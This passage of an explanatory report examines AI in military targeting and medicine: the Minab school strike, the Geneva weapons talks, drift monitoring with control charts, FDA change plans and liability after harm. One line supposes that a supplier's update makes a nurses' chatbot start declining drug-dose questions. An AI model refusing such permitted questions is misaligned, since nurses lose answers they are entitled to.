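The best-supported finding is that the US military's information was years old. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated them between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's study of satellite pictures, reported by Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had its own website. US intelligence maps still didn't show that it had been separated from the base, according to a preliminary military assessment described in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. An analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but colleagues missed the note and the military's systems didn't share it, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick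 thousands of targets*.

Other claims rest on unnamed sources. Three people told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, including alerts displayed by the targeting software itself (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). If they are right, people overrode a correct warning from a machine. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), Bloomberg's sources described an unreleased Pentagon review that blamed old imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. That summary comes from a partisan newsletter, and its headline goes further than the sources' account.

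Nobody has publicly established what AI did in this strike. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause, and the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which adds that the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October. David Petraeus, the retired general, gave no evidence for his belief about the final decision. Accounts of Claude's part in the wider campaign also conflict. The officials who spoke to The New York Times said that it doesn't directly create targets, while The Decoder reports that it suggested about 1,000 on the first day.

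Human error and AI error can both contribute to the same mistake. Suppose the software proposed the building from an old record and an officer approved it from the same record. Ten minutes of review instead of ten seconds would not have changed the answer, because the officer had nothing to compare the record with. A recent photograph or the school's website would have helped more than extra time. Newswav's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, as saying that "humans will always make final decisions" on what to shoot. That could be true of Minab, but it would answer only the authority check in the table.

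Missing records are themselves a failure of oversight. When outsiders asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that killed civilians, the Pentagon said it couldn't determine whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. The Pentagon could have answered quickly if it had a log of who approved each target, what information they used and how long they took.

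A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States committed war crimes in the conflict (Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026)). The US military had not officially accepted responsibility for the school strike by then. Central Command has tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Software that compares old records with new pictures might well have caught this error, but it won't help if it draws on the same stale database.

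### The argument over speed

On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of House members that holds hearings but can't advance bills, took evidence on military AI. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI shapes (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, so none of them spoke for the commanders who use the software. One witness, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

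The Pentagon treats the speed as an achievement. Its AI chief, Stanley (2026), cited faster coordination of targeting in the Iran campaign as proof that the approach works in testimony to a House committee in May. Joseph Votel, a retired general, supports using AI to help select targets because it can search far more data than people can. David Deptula, who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that what matters is whether AI supports the chain of decisions leading to a strike or controls it. But AI that supports those decisions can come to control them without any change to the software if the list of targets grows and the number of reviewers doesn't.

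The bill that Axios describes would require human oversight or approval for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon, with an exemption for missile defence. For the first five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, a requirement that an inspector could check. But at Minab the out-of-date map may have counted as a non-AI source, so the bill would work better if it also required the second source to be recent.

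Congress has had trouble even following events. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* describes this problem, but also quotes a committee member, Rob Wittman, who was confident that a person was in the loop.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. By September 2026, the convention's expert group had a draft text that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch called the draft's structure, with its emphasis on the human role in using force, a valuable framework.

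The treaty's review conference in November had to decide what to do with that work. More than 100 states wanted a new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pressed for negotiations on a binding treaty within a year. But all 128 parties have to agree, and the talks broke down early on 21 November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's account, attributes the collapse to Russian objections. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also name the United States.

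The conference settled on a weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Because the mandate requires consensus, any one party can still block the result. The states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions, but the countries that build the most advanced weapons would probably not join.

Even the treaty those states wanted might not have covered the drone tool or Maven. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets themselves, but here a person confirms each box before anyone fires. Software that advises on targets falls under a broader discussion of military AI, for which governments held informal UN exchanges in June. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for those exchanges, points out that armed forces already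 use AI to help decide whom to target and to estimate harm to civilians.

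## Monitoring a system in use and controlling changes

The chief medical officer approves the sepsis alert based on three months of past records, and the army accepts the drone tool after test flights. This evidence can become outdated. The hospital may open a cancer ward or replace its blood analyser, the enemy may get better at hiding its trucks, and the supplier may release a new version of the model. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief on how Britain buys military AI, warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use. These changes usually don't trigger an error message, so someone has to check for them.

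### Changes in inputs, outcomes and software

A model learns from the inputs it receives, x, and from how often those inputs go with the outcome, P(y | x). For the alert, P(y | x) is the chance that a patient with a given set of readings has sepsis. The inputs and this probability can change independently after release, and either change causes drift. A supplier's update changes the model itself, even if the patients stay the same.

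| What changed | Sepsis alert | Drone tool |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The new cancer ward's patients have blood counts that the model rarely saw in training | The unit moves from desert to snow |
| Link between inputs and outcomes | Ambulance crews start giving antibiotics, so patients arrive with the same readings but fewer develop sepsis | Farmers buy old army trucks, so the same shape is more often a civilian vehicle |
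| Model | The supplier installs version 2.4, and the same patient gets a different score | Engineers retrain the detector on last month's video |

A hospital can spot changed inputs within a day because it doesn't need to know who had sepsis. For example, it can track how many patients have no white cell count on record. A changed link between the inputs and sepsis shows up only after doctors have established who had sepsis, which can take weeks, and an army may never find out what was under the trees. An update is the easiest change to detect. The hospital can run the same 1,000 old records through the alert every night. The example alert always gives the same record the same score, so any difference in scores means someone has changed the software.

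The remedies differ too. If the new analyser sends results in the wrong units, engineers should repair the feed rather than retrain the model. A model retrained on the faulty data would produce wrong scores again as soon as someone corrected the units.

### A control chart for the sepsis alert

A control chart plots one figure over time, with limits that chance alone would rarely cross. Take the earlier hospital where 6% of patients had sepsis and the alert had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flagged 1,420 of 10,000 admissions, or 14.2%. With 500 admissions a week, the standard error of the weekly rate is

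√(0.142 × 0.858 ÷ 500) ≈ 1.56 percentage points

Limits set three standard errors either side of the usual rate are about 9.5% and 18.9%. The hospital expects about 71 flagged patients a week, and investigates if there are fewer than 48 or more than 94. If nothing has changed, chance will cause a false alarm about once in seven years. Rates also vary with the season, so the hospital should calculate its usual rate from at least a full year of data.

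A breach shows that the alert rate has probably changed, but not why. Suppose the alert flags 110 patients in one week, or 22% of admissions. If it were still working as before, about 17% of that week's admissions would have sepsis, nearly three times the usual share. The wards would probably have noticed an increase that large, so the team should first check the software version and the laboratory feed.

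The chart is poor at revealing small changes. If the true alert rate rose to 16%, the first breach would come after about six months on average. The hospital could also investigate whenever the rate stays above its usual level for eight weeks in a row. That rule alone would detect the same change in about four months, but would cause more false alarms.

A worse problem is that the alert can fail badly while firing almost as often. In a normal week it catches 24 of 30 septic patients and wrongly flags 47 others. If its sensitivity fell to 50%, it would miss 15 septic patients instead of six. The alert rate would fall only to about 12.4%, well inside the limits, and the chart would take most of a year on average to show a breach. If false alerts also rose by nine a week, the average rate wouldn't change. The chart can therefore give early warning with little effort, but the hospital still has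 to check the alerts against patients' outcomes.

### When treatment changes the results

That check is harder once nurses and doctors act on the alert. Suppose early antibiotics stop six of the 24 correctly flagged patients from meeting the definition of sepsis. The hospital's records then count those six as false alarms and show 18 correct alerts out of 71, or 25%, when the true figure is 34%. Measured sensitivity also falls, from 80% to 75%.

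If the maker retrains the model on those records, the training data will count six patients with early signs of sepsis as not septic. The next version may give similar patients lower scores, so nurses may reach them later.

The error can also be in the opposite direction. This may have happened in the study by Wong and colleagues, where orders prompted by the alert could count towards a diagnosis of sepsis.

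The most rigorous solution is to hide a random share of the alerts and compare patients whose alerts were hidden with those whose alerts were shown. An ethics board might allow this in a trial, but few hospitals would want to withhold warnings routinely. An easier option is for nurses to record what they find at the bedside before treatment starts, and for reviewers to read a sample of the notes.

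Reviewers also need to look for missed cases among unflagged patients. In a normal week, only six of the 429 unflagged patients are missed cases, so a random sample of 50 would contain fewer than one on average. It is better to review everyone who later went into intensive care or had bacteria in their blood. This finds many of the most serious misses, but it can't give an unbiased estimate of sensitivity.

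### Changes the FDA approves in advance

When the link between readings and sepsis has changed, the maker will usually want to retrain the model. A retrained model is a changed medical device, so a US maker may need to apply to the FDA again before selling it. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get approval for specified changes in advance. Such plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington, several years before Congress authorised them.

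The FDA published its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024 and the current final version in August 2025. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency reviews the plan as part of the device's application. The manufacturer can then make each change listed in the plan without applying again.

A plan has three parts, the first of which describes the changes. For example, the sepsis alert's maker might propose to retrain the model once a year on newer records, using the same inputs and the same kind of decision trees.

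The second part is the test protocol, which the FDA calls a modification protocol. According to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025), it covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. For the alert, the protocol could require the maker to keep the latest three months of records out of training and test the new version on them. The new version would have to meet the three thresholds in the hospital's requirement, including the one for patients flagged before treatment. The maker would then release it on one ward first, tell users what had changed, and keep the old version ready.

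The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of the changes. The retrained alert might work better on the new cancer ward but worse for transplant patients. The maker has to explain how the protocol would reveal this, for example by testing transplant patients separately.

A change plan can't cover every change a maker might want to make. In 2024 the FDA also issued a draft on change plans for all kinds of device. Under that draft, a plan should contain "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated", as quoted in King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*. The FDA Group, a consultancy, lists changes that the draft treats as generally unsuitable: fixes for safety problems or recalls, new patient populations, and changes that may need new clinical data.

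| Proposed change to the alert | What the maker can do |
|---|---|
| Yearly retraining that passes every test | Release it under the plan |
| Yearly retraining that catches only 55% of cases, below the 60% threshold | Keep the old version |
| Extending the alert to children | Apply again |
| Using low scores to decide who can go home | Apply again, because the intended use has changed |
| An urgent repair after a fault hid some alerts | Follow the FDA's usual rules on whether a change needs a new application |

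The protocol should compare each new version with the one the FDA first authorised. If it instead allowed a loss of two percentage points of sensitivity from the previous version, five yearly updates could each pass and together lower the alert's sensitivity from 70% to 60%.

Other countries may adopt similar plans. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finished a document on how agencies can adopt them.

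Even when an update arrives under an approved plan, a hospital's existing assurance case covers only the old version. Before switching from version 2.3 to version 2.4, for example, the hospital should run the new version silently alongside the old one.

### The draft guidance on a device's whole life

A change plan covers changes the maker intends, but not unintended drift in performance. Lenz points out that under the FDA's quality rules, design changes trigger new verification after release, but a generative AI product's performance may drift without a design change.

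The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 covers AI devices from design to use, including transparency, bias and monitoring after release. Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, told a conference in April that models may become less accurate over time and that this can affect patients (MedTech Dive, 2026). Tarver also said that the centre planned to finish the guidance.

The FDA guidance is still a draft. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on the lower-priority "B-list", but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it is now among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. Makers can follow the draft in the meantime as a reasonable guide to what reviewers may ask. But a hospital can't assume that the maker of an alert has a monitoring plan, so it should ask to see one before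 buying.

### What hospitals take on

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published joint guidance for hospitals on using AI responsibly. It recommends that hospitals put someone in charge of AI, protect privacy and tell patients about AI where appropriate, secure the data, monitor quality, report safety events confidentially, assess risk and bias, and train staff.

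Monitoring of the sepsis alert starts before purchase, when the hospital should ask how the maker tested it and whether the test patients were like its own. After release, the hospital should check the alert's results regularly and report problems to the maker and its own leaders. Checks should be closer for tools that directly affect care, which would include this one. The guidance is voluntary and leaves the hospital to choose the measures and limits, such as those on the control chart.

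Small hospitals may struggle to do this. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that small, rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff and technical resources to manage complex AI, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Small hospitals also have fewer patients, and so less data to monitor. At a hospital with 50 admissions a week, the control chart's upper limit is 29% and the lower limit falls below zero, so the alert could stop firing without breaching it. The hospital could plot ten weeks at a time, but would then wait more than two months for each point. Pooling results with other hospitals would be faster, though it could hide a fault at just one of them.

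It would help if manufacturers did more of the monitoring. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI gives them that responsibility, but says that clinicians and hospitals may also have a role. The manufacturer could sensibly compare hospitals while each hospital checks its own data feeds and patients, since the manufacturer may not know that a ward has changed its analyser.

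### Taking a military system out of use

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive requires staff to monitor both a system's operating conditions and its performance at an "appropriate" rate, but it sets no specific interval for either. Staff can check the drone tool's operating conditions fairly easily, for example by seeing that it has started to snow. Its performance is harder to measure because nobody knows how many enemy vehicles it missed.

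The unit can roughly estimate the share of vehicles the tool finds by parking ten of its own under the drone's route each week. If the tool normally finds 80% of them, it will find four or fewer by chance in less than one week in 100, so a result that low is a good reason to stop and investigate. Enemy vehicles may be harder to find than the unit's own, so the estimate may be too high for them.

Once the tool leaves its acceptable bounds, it must be withdrawn pending a review. The directive also requires staff to halt "in a safe manner" any system that is causing severe harm or poses a catastrophic risk. How a system is halted hardly matters for a tool that draws boxes, but cutting off software that steers an aircraft could cause a crash. The directive therefore has teams consider whether a failing system should stop safely or keep operating in some form.

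Withdrawing a system can also endanger the people who rely on it. Suppose two analysts use the drone tool to watch six video feeds and protect a convoy, and snow cuts the share of vehicles the tool finds from 80% to 30%. Without the tool, each analyst can watch only one feed properly. If they find 70% of the vehicles on those two feeds, and vehicles are spread evenly across all six, they will find 23% of the total, slightly less than the tool still finds in snow.

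Snow may also make the tool mistake more farm trucks for military vehicles. The commander could keep using the tool to warn the convoy but stop using it to propose targets, because a false warning might only delay the convoy, while a false target could get a farmer killed. The analysts should also watch two feeds in full, because they now know how much the tool misses.

The directive accepts that ethical risks may need "trade-offs" with military requirements, and requires an organisation's senior officer for responsible AI to ensure that staff identify and manage the resulting risks. It doesn't explain how this fits with the duty to withdraw. This is best read as letting military need affect where the team sets the acceptable bounds, but not excuse ignoring them later. If military need could excuse that, the duty would be weakest in combat, when mistakes are most likely to kill someone.

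In a real emergency, a unit might not follow an absolute rule to stop using a failing system. The team could decide beforehand who outside the unit can approve continued use, for which tasks and for how many hours, and require a written record. The unit should also practise working without the tool. Otherwise the commander may keep a failing system running because nobody remembers how to do the job by hand.

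### Moving a system to another unit

The directive treats the transfer of a system as a new decision about risk. The senior officer for responsible AI who hands it over must ensure that the receiving organisation has proper lines of accountability. The officer who takes it on must understand and accept the risk. Staff must also analyse any differences between the old and new equipment.

Suppose a unit in the desert passes the drone tool to one in Norway. The new unit needs the list of approved conditions, the known errors, the software version and the incident log. It can't reuse the old unit's usual alert rate, because the traffic and weather are different. Until it has collected several weeks of its own data, it has no baseline for a control chart, so it should plant more test vehicles and rely on the tool less.

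### Why contracts rarely pay for retesting

The ministry's directive requires new tests after an update, but CSIS finds that monitoring and continuing assurance have not yet become concrete contract terms. This is partly because the ministry's buying process was developed for ships, tanks and aircraft, which don't behave differently when the data around them change. Its standard contract terms deal with patents, designs and technical documents, and weren't written with training data or model parameters in mind. A team without access to the data and parameters may be unable to retrain the model or investigate a fault.

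Contracts also too often treat work after delivery as an optional extra, so monitoring has no guaranteed funding and depends on goodwill. CSIS wants every AI contract to fund monitoring and retraining, and to set agreed triggers for considering a retrain, such as signs of drift, incident reports or a change in the operating environment. Each decision would have a named owner.

Full retesting after every update may also take too long. CSIS cites a 2025 warning from the European Defence Agency that military AI needs updates faster than the full qualification process allows. It proposes a quicker process for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data for the same conditions, and full checks for new designs, new conditions or a changed risk profile.

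This resembles the FDA's change plans, and it would be better than skipping the tests. But retraining for the same conditions is not always routine. If last month's video contained inflatable tanks that analysts had labelled as real, the retrained model would be more likely to flag decoys as real tanks. The quick route should therefore require the model to pass tests on a fixed set of old cases and on some recent ones that independent staff have labelled.

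### Language models that the supplier updates

Suppose the hospital adds a chatbot to answer nurses' questions, and the chatbot uses a general-purpose language model that another company runs on its own computers. That company can change the model for millions of customers at once, perhaps without telling the chatbot's maker. The FDA recognises this problem in its discussion paper, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

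The change may affect more than accuracy. According to Hall Render, the underlying model can influence which questions a product refuses and how it formats its answers. A new version might start declining questions about drug doses. It might also write "needs prompt attention" where the old version wrote "urgent", and hospital software that calls a doctor only when it finds the word "urgent" would then fail to call one.

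The maker can ask for a fixed version of the model, but this only postpones the problem if the supplier later retires that version. It can also test the chatbot every night with 500 questions from a large bank. If the chatbot normally gets ten wrong (2%), a limit set three standard errors above that is just over 19. An update that doubled the error rate would produce about 20 wrong answers, so one night's test would miss it nearly half the time. Comparing the old and new versions' answers to the same questions would be more sensitive, but the old version must still be available.

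The FDA holds that the device maker must evaluate the finished product, no matter who built the model inside it. The agency has asked how makers could detect and respond to suppliers' updates, including through contracts and technical controls. Arnold & Porter describes options for handling these updates, from recording them in the maker's own quality system to getting FDA authorisation before they take effect. Prior authorisation would be hard to apply if the maker learned of an update only after it had happened.

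The FDA is also considering voluntary files in which model developers could give it confidential information about their models. Device makers could refer to a file if the developer gave permission. This would help with the first approval, but the file would be of little use after a model update unless the developer also revised it.

The paper asks whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. It would be a poor trade for the nurses' chatbot unless the maker could quickly detect a harmful update and switch back to the previous version.

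Armed forces can avoid surprise updates by running a model in systems that its supplier can't reach, as US agencies did with Claude. A military team can then test each new version before installing it, but the old version's faults remain until the new one is installed. For services that the supplier still controls, CSIS recommends a minimum notice period before a model is materially changed or withdrawn. The notice has to be long enough for retesting. If retesting takes eight weeks and the supplier gives 30 days' notice, the unit will have to use an untested model or go without.

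## Deciding who answers when harm occurs

Careful monitoring reduces harm but doesn't eliminate it, and sooner or later the sepsis alert or the drone tool will contribute to a death. Someone then has to explain what happened, someone may have to pay compensation, and people will want to know who is to blame. These three roles can fall to different people. Some philosophers argue that when a machine has learned its behaviour, it may be unfair to blame anyone.

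### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made the argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). It runs roughly as follows:

1. People can fairly answer for what a machine does only if they can control it and predict its behaviour.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The operator answers for the results of using it as the manual describes, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't behave as the manual describes.
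3. A learning machine acts on rules that no person wrote, and the rules may keep changing after it leaves the factory.
4. Neither the operator nor the manufacturer can therefore predict or control it well enough.
5. So nobody can fairly answer for some of the harm it does.

Matthias thought society had to either give up such machines or find a way to live with the gap.

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. Sparrow holds that killing in war is permissible only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths, because the enemy is owed at least that much respect. He then rules out each candidate. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong target, and they can't predict the choices of a truly autonomous weapon. The commander ordered its use but did not choose the target. The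 machine can't suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical and compares them to child soldiers, whom commanders can't fully control and who don't deserve full blame.

Neither argument fits the two example systems well, because both models stay fixed after training and a person acts on each output. Matthias's fourth premise also fails to distinguish predicting individual errors from predicting how often errors occur. Nobody can predict which septic patients the alert will miss, but a hospital that sets it to catch 60% of cases knows that it will miss about 40%. Similarly, a brewer who knows that one bottle in a thousand explodes can't escape blame by saying that nobody knew which one would.

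The argument is stronger when several AI systems act on each other's outputs. Zampaglione and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn that interactions between the parts of battle-management software can make it behave unexpectedly, which might lead to poor intelligence or inaccurate targeting. No one can accept a known error rate unless someone has measured how often this happens.

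### Accepting, sharing and assigning responsibility

Commanders already answer for weapons they can't fully control. An officer who shells a position near a village is responsible for choosing to fire shells that scatter, even without choosing where each one lands. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) goes further, proposing that a senior officer could agree in advance to take the blame for whatever an autonomous weapon does.

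Such a promise would give the victims someone to question, but it would not make the officer guilty if the officer had no way to learn of the defect. It might also make everyone else less careful, since an engineer who skipped a test would know that somebody else had volunteered to take the blame.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility*, Schulzke (2013) divides responsibility among developers and commanders according to what each controlled. The usual objection is the "problem of many hands". If 20 people each made a small, excusable mistake, nobody's fault may seem large enough to match a death. But two engineers who ignored the same warning can each be fully to blame, because blame isn't a fixed quantity to be shared out. Investigators should therefore ask whether each person fell short, not what percentage of the blame each one bears.

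Assigning duties in advance makes it easier to decide who is at fault. An engineer who was assigned to test the detector on water tankers and didn't is at fault, even if the engineer couldn't have foreseen the particular strike that followed.

Someone can also die even when everyone involved has done their duty. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, compare weapons to bridges, which engineers build to an agreed tolerance. If a weapon meets a properly chosen tolerance, perhaps nobody is to blame for the failures within it. This seems right about blame, but the person killed had no say in the tolerance, and the family still deserves an explanation and compensation.

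The remaining gap is fairly small. It covers harm that occurs even though people chose the duties well and carried them out. A more common problem is that people blame the wrong person.

### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest an automated system often absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the system and its makers instead. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel led operators to think the valve had closed, but it showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts still stressed the operators' errors.

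The person who takes the blame when an automated system fails may have done something wrong. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, that the software did not account for pedestrians away from crossings, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver deserved some blame, but the people who designed the software and the test programme had made the crash more likely.

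Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) describe the medical version in *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence*. A clinician can draw away liability as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. If software only recommends, the clinician makes the final decision and may have to answer for all of it, including the parts nobody at the bedside could check.

An experiment suggests how jurors might treat such clinicians. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) told US adults about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed, but only 50% did if the AI had missed it too, even though the radiologist's mistake was the same. Doctors who expect to be judged this way may order a further scan every time the AI flags something,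 even when they are fairly sure the flag is wrong.

### Whom a patient can sue

In a malpractice claim, the patient has to show that a clinician fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this caused the harm. A sepsis alert that stays silent only partly excuses the clinician, because a court can still find a nurse negligent if a competent nurse would have noticed the patient's fast pulse anyway. The standard also changes as practice changes, so a hospital without a sepsis alert might one day have to defend that choice.

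The hospital usually pays for its employees' negligence. It can also be liable for its own, for example if it switched on the alert without testing it or left a ward short of nurses.

Suing the maker is harder in the United States. The patient generally has to prove a defect in the product or its warnings, and courts disagree about whether software on its own is a product. A maker can often meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. Patients also can't bring most state-law claims over a class III device that the FDA has fully approved. They can usually bring such claims over a class II device, so the sepsis alert's maker would probably lack that protection.

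A tool's licence can also affect who is liable. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence, which the patient had not negotiated, left final medical decisions to doctors.

The European Union is making such claims easier. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put its new Product Liability Directive into national law, and the new rules cover products that go on sale after that date. Software counts as a product under these rules. A patient needs to prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. Once the patient has shown a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if the maker refuses. A court can also presume a defect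 or a causal link if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient has shown that the defect or link is likely.

The maker stays liable for faults that its later updates introduce. It also can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient, so the term that protected the Alabama developer wouldn't help there.

Even so, a patient the alert missed might not win. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. If the maker said clearly that the alert misses 40% of cases, a court may decide it was as safe as promised. A maker can also argue that scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, unless the member state has removed that defence. The European Commission proposed a companion law on claims that do require proof of fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

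### The dispute over developers in late 2026

Commenters on the FDA's discussion paper in October 2026 argued about accountability. Vaidya reports that the doctors' and hospitals' groups that wanted developers held responsible said developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. ATA Action, a telemedicine lobby group, also called for manufacturers to be accountable, according to Pennic's *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). But the group wants the FDA to compare a device with the care patients would realistically get without it, which in some rural areas means waiting months or getting no care.

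On 29 October the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, proposed dividing liability among physicians, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) notes that the proposal also targets indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract agrees to cover the other's losses. A hospital that signs one in the vendor's favour may have to pay for the vendor's mistakes. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the AMA argues that each party should answer for its own part.

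Two weeks later the AMA asked for legislation to protect physicians if an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a product, the AMA would hold both that organisation and the vendor responsible for harmful errors. Bettelheim gives one of the AMA's examples, in which software makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results and the physician can't verify the inputs.

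AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, asked the FDA to keep its present methods for evaluating these products. It also opposes monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) wants the agency to evaluate a device on specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and to avoid broad claims of "competency" that imply human-like ability. This would make the tests clearer, but it would also give an injured patient a narrower promise to hold the developer to.

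The providers are right that only the developer can find some faults, such as training labels that came from billing codes. But the developer can't repair a hospital's laboratory feed or add nurses to a night shift. "Developer" is also ambiguous when one company sells the chatbot and another trained its model. Applied Clinical Trials reports that the FDA would still expect the seller to demonstrate safety itself.

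The AMA's shield depends on what counts as using a product as intended. If the vendor's instructions tell doctors to verify every output independently, almost nobody will follow them, and the shield will rarely apply. If it did apply, it could leave the patient worse off, because combined with a licence like the one in Alabama, it would mean the family could sue neither the doctor nor the developer. The insurance requirement would help only if patients could also make a claim against the developer. The AMA has an obvious interest in fewer claims against doctors, but doctors are often poorly placed to prevent these errors.

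### States, commanders and military suppliers

A state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, even when soldiers disobey orders. It is still responsible for a strike if the mistake came from a detector. But it owes compensation only if it broke a rule, and the law of armed conflict allows for honest error if the attackers did everything feasible to verify the target. The right to claim normally belongs to the victims' state, so the victims themselves may have to rely on a voluntary payment. The US military rejected the claim of the man who survived its 2019 strike in Syria.

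Commanders can be guilty of war crimes their subordinates commit. Prosecutors must show that the commander had effective control over the subordinate, had the required knowledge, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish the crime. The knowledge requirement varies. Under Additional Protocol I, the commander must have known of the crime or had information that should have alerted them to it. The International Criminal Court can also convict a military commander who "should have known" of the crime, which makes it riskier for commanders not to ask what their subordinates are doing.

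Command responsibility fits AI badly because it applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime. A detector has no intentions, so it can't commit a war crime, and an analyst who honestly mistakes a farm truck for a military one hasn't committed one either. A commander who keeps using a detector after learning that it wrongly marks water tankers has personally made a bad decision, but carelessness is usually not enough for a war crime, because most war crimes require intent.

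US law also limits suits against suppliers. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a helicopter's escape hatch, the Supreme Court protected military contractors from design defect claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that only the supplier knew about. These conditions are harder to apply to a neural network than to a hatch. The Pentagon might specify that a detector find 80% of tanks, but nobody specifies how it will respond to a water tanker. A supplier that hid poor test results should lose this protection because it failed to warn the government.

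Foreign victims have a further obstacle. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the government and the makers of the ship's air-defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court dismissed both sets of claims, holding that the makers owed no duty of care to people whom US forces attack in combat, even by mistake. Judges have since disagreed about how far this protection extends to contractors.

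### How the British directive assigns duties

Because courts may find nobody liable, the armed forces' own rules matter a great deal. The UK Ministry of Defence holds that only humans are moral agents, so people remain responsible for what its AI does. But its directive adds that a system's behaviour is "not solely the responsibility of the operator or the duty holder" (the senior person accountable for an activity's safety), because the outcome depends on work done throughout the system's life. For example, an analyst who confirms a detection had no say in whether the training images were labelled correctly.

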